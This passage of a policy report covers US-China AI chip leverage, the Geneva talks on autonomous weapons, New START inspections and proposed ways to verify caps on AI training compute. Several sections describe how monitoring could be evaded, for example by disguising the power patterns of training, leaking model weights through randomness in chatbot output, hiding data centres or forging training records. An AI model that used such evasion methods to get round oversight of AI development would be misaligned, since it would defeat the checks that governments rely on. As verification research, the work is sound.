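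Export controls on advanced chips give Washington something to bargain with. It could allow sales of better chips if China accepted limits on large training runs, and stop them if China broke the agreement. The controls may also persuade Beijing that it would lose an unrestrained race, which would make limits more attractive. Some of this leverage depends on how few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

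Washington's leverage shrinks as China becomes less dependent on American chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, Washington still has time to bargain. But Chinese models have narrowed the gap in benchmark scores despite the controls, which suggests that access to better chips may be worth less to Beijing than Washington assumes.

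Export controls can also make it harder to agree on a limit. Chinese officials who already think the United States wants to hold China back will probably see a compute cap as another way to do so. On the American side, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). If a rival can copy the results of a large training run, the country that paid for it has less reason to share safety methods and more reason to tighten controls.

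China has leverage as well. In 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, in response to American tariffs. In September 2026, Washington was still asking for shipments to return to levels it considered appropriate. Each country can hurt the other's industry, and either could use this leverage to enforce an agreement on AI or to extract an unrelated concession, such as a tariff cut. Seeking unrelated concessions may be hard to resist as long as the same officials negotiate trade and AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents left Shenzhen with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

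Restrictions on rented computing power make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models abroad, but they may also leave the US government with less information. An American supplier can see at least how many chips a foreign customer rents and for how long, which it can no longer do if Chinese customers move to Chinese data centres with Chinese chips. The US government may accept that loss if it only wants to slow China down, but it should weigh the loss if it hopes to negotiate a compute cap, because the cap would have to cover chips that no American company had made, sold or rented out.

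## Defining the weapon and choosing the forum: the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have hardly begun to negotiate limits on advanced AI, but since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person's help. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. They are the longest-running talks on military AI but have not yet produced a binding rule. Delegates have spent much of the time arguing over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Critics increasingly doubt that the forum will ever produce a treaty, because any country can block a decision.

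### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has met since 2017. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from that December, describes an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand, for example by programming it to look for tanks.

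The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy uses similar words but leaves out "identify". It also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the US delegation applied this distinction to a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at a particular tank, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle an area and select a tank on its own.

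The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit. The ICRC supported the expert group's definition in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

China's approach is much narrower. In 2022 it described a category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that are lethal, involve no human at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn by themselves in unexpected ways. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it.

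Delegates have argued at length over single verbs in the definition. The expert group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* described the word as one of the most debated issues of the September session. Each verb joined by "and" narrows the definition, because a government could avoid it by having a person do one of the tasks, however briefly. If a soldier confirmed that the shapes on a screen were tanks and software then chose which to destroy, the government could say that the weapon did not identify its own targets.

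On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how members understood the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or a specific group, such as a particular formation, but not if they have chosen only a class of targets and left the weapon to find them.

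### Three weapons compared

A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, tracks incoming missiles by radar and can open fire by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so sailors cannot approve each burst.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target. It compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on the source of any match.

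The third weapon is a small drone whose operator selects a tank on a screen. If jamming cuts the link, the drone follows the tank with its own camera and completes the attack. The table also shows what happens if the drone loses sight of that tank and looks for another.

| Weapon and use | Expert group | Red Cross | United States | China's "unacceptable" category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the crew can switch it off |
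| Loitering munition hunting for radars | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it does not learn |
| Drone finishing an attack on the chosen tank | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Drone choosing another tank after losing its link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a person was involved earlier |

The first three definitions give much the same answers, while a ban on China's category would leave every weapon in the table untouched.

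The expert group's answer on the third case depended on a few words in the definition. One proposal would have excluded a weapon from the definition only if people had determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". Under that wording, the drone would arguably have become autonomous when its link failed, because nobody chose the moment of the strike. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate objected that the essential question was who had chosen the target.

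The definitions differ more over a drone that can search for tanks but whose crew always picks the target. In American practice it is semi-autonomous. The expert group's emphasis on capability suggests that it is autonomous, although the exclusion for targets chosen by people suggests that it is not.

"Specific group of targets" is also a flexible phrase. A commander who has seen ten tanks on a road can send ten munitions and let each choose its own tank without using an autonomous weapon as the group defines it. If the commander names a whole armoured brigade, spread over hundreds of square kilometres, the munitions have to do most of the searching, but a lawyer could still call the brigade a specific group.

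### What the draft rules would restrict

A broad definition of autonomous weapons need not lead to a broad ban. The Pentagon counts the ship's gun as autonomous, but exempts such defences from the senior review it requires for many other autonomous weapons. The expert group's December draft would not automatically ban any of the three weapons either. It would forbid the use of autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as required by international humanitarian law (the law on the conduct of war). Under the draft, states should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensure that weapons can be deactivated or can disable themselves.

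The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two stronger rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because software cannot reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but not while it carries commuters in the afternoon, and a weapon launched in the morning might not detect the change. The December draft contained a looser restriction to "military objects", but the ICRC found no such limit in the July draft of the final report.

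Lawyers also disagree about when a person has to judge whether an attack is lawful. The Red Cross thinks that when users activate the weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, objects in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the law requires attackers to verify the particular object they are about to hit. When a crew launches a Harpy, nobody knows which radar it will hit, so the weapon has to do part of the checking. He argues that if the law reserved every such judgement for people, no autonomous weapon could be legal, a conclusion the Red Cross does not accept.

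Sari's logic is persuasive, but it makes the Red Cross's proposed limits more useful. Software has far fewer chances to make a mistake when a munition searches an empty stretch of sea for an hour than when it searches a city for a day.

### The consensus rule

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all 128 accepted it. In practice, governments influence each other and smaller ones often give way, so lasting objections tend to come from military powers.

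In return, those powers take part. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that the CCW, unlike some other weapons treaties, includes all the major powers. Russia calls the CCW the best possible platform for discussing autonomous weapons, presumably in part because other states can't outvote it there.

The drawback of working through the CCW is slow progress. Its last new protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind by war, dates from 2003. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The expert group did agree on its report in September 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as "significantly watered down". Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.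 Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what the expert group would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to negotiate a binding protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed finishing by 2028, with 15 days of negotiation each year. Most states present supported his timetable early in the week.

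In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of the advocacy group Lex International described how the text changed on the last night. In his account, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

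The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group's previous mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. A complete instrument is a more definite goal, so the Swiss government had some reason to call the result a "significant step forward". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after they have drafted it. Because the group works by consensus, any party can still block the text or insist that it be voluntary.

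The United States preferred voluntary norms. Its delegation had said years earlier, in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), that it considered existing humanitarian law "robust and coherent" enough to regulate the technology. Russia made a similar case at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The dispute between Sari and the Red Cross suggests that existing law is less settled than the United States and Russia maintain.

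The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Campaigners fear that autonomous weapons will become too common to regulate by the time governments agree.

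They also point to the size of the majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the conference. The count includes states that were only open to negotiating binding rules. Even if all 98 are parties to the CCW, 30 other parties are not on the list.

### Votes and separate treaties

In the UN General Assembly, a few states cannot block a resolution that the majority supports. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Two years earlier, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed the Assembly's resolution on autonomous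 weapons. The October text called for "an instrument" without saying that it must be binding, which may explain why many more than 98 states supported it.

The resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate, but the Assembly can start treaty talks itself or adopt a finished treaty. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. China joined in 2020, but Russia never has. *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British advocacy group Article 36, recommends moving the talks on autonomous weapons to a forum where nobody can block progress, and mentions the Assembly as a possibility.

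A coalition could also negotiate outside the UN. Canada launched talks on a landmine ban in 1996 and Norway began talks on cluster munitions in 2007, both after the CCW had failed to agree on strong rules. Each effort produced a treaty within two years that bans the weapons completely and requires members to destroy their stocks. More than 100 states belong to each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. In 2023, the United States gave cluster munitions to Ukraine, which is also outside the cluster munitions treaty.

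The choice between wide membership and strong rules depends partly on who uses the weapon. Suppose a weak rule that everyone accepts would prevent 10 per cent of unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons. A total ban that stopped all such attacks by its members would prevent more if those members would otherwise carry out 20 per cent of the attacks, but fewer if they would carry out only 5 per cent. A ban might also influence countries that don't join, by discouraging companies from making the weapon or by making its use embarrassing. This influence is more likely for a cheap weapon that many countries buy than for one that the great powers build for themselves.

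### The military AI summits

A third approach is to invite governments to endorse voluntary principles. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The summits address all military uses of AI, including intelligence and planning, so they include systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. More than 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action. About 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

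The United States used the first summit to launch its own Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, review them for compliance with the law and keep the ability to switch them off. Nearly 60 have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration's standing in 2026 is uncertain because the United States has since refused to sign in A Coruña and voted against UN resolutions on military AI.

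| Forum | How it decides | United States, Russia and China | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus | All are parties | Two years to draft an instrument |
| General Assembly | Majority vote | United States and Russia opposed the October resolution | Non-binding call for negotiations |
| Landmine and cluster munition treaties | Willing states negotiate, and others may join | None has joined | Complete bans for members |
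| REAIM summits | Each state decides whether to endorse | United States and China declined in 2026 | Voluntary principles |
| Political Declaration | Each state decides whether to endorse | United States wrote it; Russia and China stayed out | Voluntary principles |

Voluntary declarations have not overcome great-power resistance, because a government that cannot block a declaration can still ignore it. The summits have also lost support as they have become more specific. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, warns that states may be missing a chance to connect their work on autonomous weapons with these wider discussions of military AI.

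### Humanitarian rules and nuclear danger

The main purpose of the Geneva talks is humanitarian. The expert group's December draft has rules to protect civilians but does not mention nuclear forces. The Seoul blueprint, which is voluntary, called for human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The first version of the Political Declaration, also voluntary, contained the same provision, but the United States removed it before publishing the final version in November 2023.

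A weapon can comply with humanitarian rules and still endanger nuclear stability. The Red Cross would allow autonomous attacks on missiles, military radars and warships, which are military by nature and often far from civilians. But an attack on an early-warning radar in an empty desert might set off the escalation through entanglement that Acton described, even if it harmed no civilians.

Some of the draft rules would reduce this danger as a side effect. A limit on the search area would make a munition less likely to stray from a battlefield to a missile base, and a way to deactivate it would let a government call off an attack that its rival had misread. These rules would help most if the nuclear powers accepted them, so a treaty without the United States and Russia would do little for nuclear stability, even if it protected civilians elsewhere.

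Negotiators who wanted to prevent nuclear escalation would choose different targets to protect. They could, for example, require armed forces to leave the signals of early-warning radars out of the target libraries of munitions such as the Harpy. An enemy might respond by making its air-defence radars imitate the protected ones, so armed forces would probably accept the rule only for large, fixed radars whose locations both sides already knew.

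## Verifying compliance

Satellites cannot check compliance with a rule that keeps early-warning radars out of a munition's target library, because the library is a computer file. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, works best for weapons that are large, few and slow to change. The most developed example is New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026. Researchers who want to check limits on AI have borrowed several of its methods, but most of these adaptations are still experiments or designs.

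### How New START counted weapons

Every six months, each country gave the other an updated database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. Between updates, it reported most changes within five days. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique number that inspectors could check against the database. Each country also gave at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other could observe the departure by satellite. According to a U.S. State Department overview, the treaty banned interference with national technical means, the satellites and other remote tools that each country used to monitor the other.

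Inspectors made on-site spot checks to test whether the declarations were true. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since February 2011, or about 60 notifications for every inspection.

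The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, for up to five launches a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Telemetry had mattered more under START I, the 1991 treaty. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) explains, START I counted every missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had carried in tests, and telemetry helped to establish that number. This rule overstated the totals. In July 2009, the United States declared more than 5,900 warheads under START I's rules, while the Pentagon put the number actually deployed below 2,200. New START instead counted the warheads on each missile, which required inspections in person.

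### One inspection, from declaration to count

*New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, describes the procedure for an American inspection of a Russian silo base. Washington gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people would land at one of two agreed airports, but did not say which base they would visit. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Within another hour, Russia had to stop moving missiles off the base, opening silo doors, and adding or removing warheads. It then had up to 24 hours to bring the inspectors there.

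At the base, the Russian escort gave the American inspectors a written list of how many warheads each missile carried and a briefing of up to an hour. The American team leader then chose one missile to inspect. Russia therefore had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would check.

The inspectors confirmed the silo's position with a satellite receiver and normally watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened it. They kept the missile or its front section in sight if the crew took it elsewhere, and checked the vehicles involved for spare warheads. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away and count the warheads. If Russia said an object on the missile was not nuclear, it had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction, and could use a radiation detector.

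During New START inspections, Russia could cover the warheads on a missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the covers protected sensitive information but had to leave the number of warheads obvious. U.S. inspectors could not use their own cameras and had to ask their hosts to photograph anything in dispute. They learned how many warheads the missile carried but very little about the warheads' design.

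### The chance of catching a violation

One missile per visit is a small sample, but random checks are more powerful than they look. If a share f of the items on a list violates the agreement, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each check has a 2 per cent chance of finding a violation, the chance that 150 checks all find nothing is 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating.

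| Share in violation | Chance of detection with 10 checks | With 150 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 2,995 |

The length of the list hardly matters unless the list is short. If 4 of 200 missiles are in violation and inspectors check 150 of the 200 without repeats, the chance of detection rises above 99 per cent.

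New START allowed at most ten warhead checks on missiles a year, so a small violation would probably have escaped notice for some time, but a larger, more serious one would probably have been found sooner. If a country with 400 missiles had put two extra warheads on eight of them, ten checks would have had only an 18 per cent chance of finding one of the eight, but the country would have gained just 16 warheads. If it had put two extra warheads on 100 missiles to gain 200, the same number of checks would have had a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile.

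The formula assumes that the host cannot guess which items the inspectors will choose, and that the inspectors always recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise it only half the time, the 95 per cent in the example drops to 78 per cent.

Above all, the formula works only if the list is complete. If a country declared 400 legal missiles and hid 30 more in a tunnel, no missile on the list would be in violation, so f would be zero and a thousand inspections of listed missiles would find nothing. New START reduced this danger by tracking missiles from the factory. It also recorded each missile's number in a database, so a missile without a recorded number would have been evidence of cheating wherever anyone saw it. To find secret nuclear plants, international inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigate the suspect sites, according to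 *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

Software causes a different problem, because anyone can copy it in seconds and hide it on a device the size of a fingernail. A country that has deleted 999 of 1,000 copies of a banned program still has the program. Even a complete list of the copies would be out of date as soon as somebody made another.

### What outsiders can observe

Newer weapons differ greatly in how much they reveal from a distance.

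| Technology | What outsiders can observe | What they cannot easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic missiles | Flight tests, and the silos of the largest types | Whether the warhead is nuclear |
| Satellites | Orbits, close approaches and debris | What is on board, and why it moved |
| Autonomous drones | Size, shape and some of the sensors | Whether a person or software picks the target |
| AI in nuclear command | Published doctrine and some exercises | What the software filters or recommends |

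*Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) argues that inspections and telemetry are increasingly unsuited to hypersonic systems and to AI in command. For hypersonic missiles, this is only partly true. Russia's Avangard glider, for example, flies on an intercontinental missile, so its silos and tests are no harder to see than those of other intercontinental missiles. Shorter-range gliders on trucks, ships and aircraft would be harder to count. An agreement that allowed only conventional gliders could use the radiation detectors New START provided for and its ban on moving anything once inspectors had named a site. A crew could still fit a nuclear warhead after the inspectors left, but would risk another inspection.

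Radars and telescopes can track most satellites, so governments could verify a rule that keeps spacecraft a certain distance from each other's early-warning satellites. A ban on weapons in orbit would be much harder to verify, because a repair craft can also be used as a weapon and an inspection before launch would expose the spacecraft's most secret design details.

A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks on its own may have the same airframe, camera and processor. Suppose a treaty requires approval, and inspectors examine 150 of an army's 10,000 drones on Monday and find no violations. They can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 2 per cent of the drones were in violation that day. If the army sends out an update on Tuesday that removes the approval step, all 10,000 may be in violation by evening. By contrast, putting extra warheads on hundreds of missiles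 would take months of work with cranes and convoys, which satellites might notice.

Inspectors could try to detect the update with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. They would record the hash of the approved software and check that it still matched on later visits. But the drone's own computer would have to report the hash, and a dishonest owner could program it to give the old one. Physical limits are harder to reverse. For example, an agreement could restrict how long a munition can stay in the air, which limits how far it can search, whatever software it runs. But on drones that armies assemble from civilian parts, someone might undo even this limit by fitting a larger battery.

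A government is unlikely to let inspectors into a nuclear command centre, but it might invite foreign officers to a mock command post and demonstrate that its staff can see the raw sensor data. This would prove that such a display exists, but not that anyone would look at it in a crisis.

Some researchers want to continue verification without the access that treaties used to provide. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes replacing on-site inspectors with "cooperative technical means" for nuclear forces. There is a precedent in START I, which let one country ask the other to move its mobile launchers into the open for satellites to photograph. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) goes further and suggests that a state could prove its own restraint without any treaty, by acting openly and using widely available monitoring tools. Both ideas suit missiles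 and spacecraft better than software, because others must be able to see the proof.

### Tracking AI chips and finding hidden data centres

Training the most capable AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which may be harder to hide than software. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a verification plan based on these chips. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep enough records to prove how each snapshot was produced, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. Ordinary consumer devices would be exempt.

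Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods developed from this approach and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They argue that inspectors must establish that declared models are what their developers say they are, that these models follow the rules, that known data centres are not used for undeclared work, and that no large data centre is hidden. A cheat would choose whichever check is easiest to evade. The table combines their findings with later work.

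| Method | What it can show | How a state might evade it | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Smuggle chips, or leave older ones off the list | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for existing ones |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the chips on site match the registry | Use a hidden site | Possible now if governments consent |
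| Network monitoring | Whether data going in and out fits the declared work | Open a secret connection, or hide data in normal output | Designed but not built |
| Power monitoring | Whether chips are training a model | Disguise the pattern of power use | Tested on single chips and simulated data centres |
| On-chip records | What each chip has computed | Tamper with the chip or its software | Some parts are in commercial use, but not secure against states |
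| Proof of training | How a declared model was made | Omit a training run, or forge part of the record | Tested on small models |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Involve few people, and choose loyal ones | Nearly ready |

A registry of AI chips would make it possible to track them individually, as unique identifiers did for missiles. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a registry is feasible because the industry is so concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chips already in use would be harder to register. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and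 Barten think most of the rest can be traced too, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

The more of those chips a site holds, the harder it is to hide. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, a site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, it fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records become less useful at about the same rate, because the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 chips or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with up to 100,000 chips if a government does try.

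Whether this is enough depends on how strict the cap is. A hidden site with 10,000 of the chips from the earlier compute-cap example could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months, so inspectors would have that long to find it. The caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with only 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably not notice, could break a 10²⁴ cap in 29 days. A strict cap would therefore be much harder to enforce than a loose one, and better training methods will keep pushing negotiators towards stricter caps.

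### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre can count its chips, but they cannot tell from serial numbers whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Switching off the whole site would prevent banned training there, and inspectors could easily confirm the shutdown with power meters, but few governments would agree to shut a site down.

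Network monitoring would check the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all this traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later pick hashes at random and demand that the operator show, in a secure facility, that the original data matches its declared work. The hashes form a complete list of the traffic, so the sampling formula applies again. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record. The design needs no chips that both sides must trust, because simple optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.

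Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of a training run, but it would not stop the run itself. It would also work only if the building had no hidden connections. Even then, an operator could hide information in the slight randomness of a chatbot's answers. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues considered, an operator with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They think more predictable software could prevent most of this leakage.

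Power meters could detect AI training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip, and software told training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. Detection was much harder when the operator tried to hide the training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reports that detection in this line of work fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against one disguise, but a second test restored it to at least 98 per cent.

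Kimpson instead used software that learns what the permitted work looks like and then flags anything else, so inspectors do not have to guess how an operator might cheat. On one H200 chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore alarms unless they appeared on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands together.

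The system can also fail without anyone noticing. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the software missed all of one type of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to control those samples as carefully as New START inspectors watched missile silos.

Monitoring a whole data centre's power use would be less intrusive than putting a probe on every chip. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise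 in the paper hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result. A disguised run on the same chips would therefore take roughly two to four times as long, giving inspectors more time to detect it.

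These figures come from simulated data centres, so they may not hold for real ones. The software also detects a regular rhythm, which work other than AI training can produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned in April that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates. The autumn's studies have begun to provide those rates. Showing that the software can tell training from other work will require tests in working data centres with a mixture of jobs.

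### Records and proofs of training

Records made by the chips would reveal the most. Some chips already have security features that can confirm which software they are running, and Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But the United States and China would each have to trust that chips designed in the other country contained no hidden flaws. A government that has the chips in its own buildings can also take them apart. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round both on-chip records and external monitoring devices until there is substantial further research.

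A developer could also prove how it made a model. One method is to save the model at regular intervals during training, so that an inspector can repeat a few segments and see whether the results match. Suppose a developer divides a run into 100,000 segments and fakes one in a thousand. Repeating 3,000 of them at random would catch the fraud 95 per cent of the time, using 3 per cent of the computation of the whole run. If the run used 10²⁶ operations, a trusted centre with 5,000 chips could repeat those segments in about 17 days.

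In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) developed a version that needs less computation. It combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats, and can show whether particular data went into the training. They tested it on models with up to two billion parameters, 250 times smaller than the model in the earlier compute cap example. *OVIG* (2026) points out that optimised training systems seldom give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit. Mathematical proofs would avoid this problem but still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

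Even a perfect proof covers only the model that the developer declares. The developer could train a second model in secret without submitting a proof, so this method is of little use unless other methods account for all the chips.

The simplest methods rely on people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. A large secret project needs many staff, and if 500 people know about a violation and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for 20 people. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because they may all believe in the project or fear the same police. AI that does more of the research will also reduce the number of people who need to know.

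### AI as an aid to inspectors and spies

Much of this monitoring would depend on AI, because people could not study every satellite image or power reading. Test results so far are good for easy cases. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

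A high detection rate can still leave analysts with many false leads. Suppose software examines 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are secret data centres. If it finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, analysts will have about 1,000 false leads. They would need other evidence, such as electricity bills or chip shipments, to narrow the list before asking for an inspection.

More accurate monitoring does not always make an agreement easier to reach, as Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. A satellite network that located every mobile missile launcher once an hour would be excellent for verifying a cap on launchers, but also for targeting them. A power meter that detects a banned training run also shows when a company is about to finish a legal one, and a registry of data centres could serve as a list of targets for sabotage.

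Daley thinks this can become a vicious circle. A country that fears spying releases less data. Its rival is then less certain about compliance and asks for more. Better analysis makes up for some of the missing data but gives the first country more reason to withhold the rest. His remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country see what the system has collected. The covers on New START's warheads worked this way, and Cankaya and colleagues' hashes would do something similar for data. Daley thinks no one has yet proven that this is possible for advanced AI against a hostile state.

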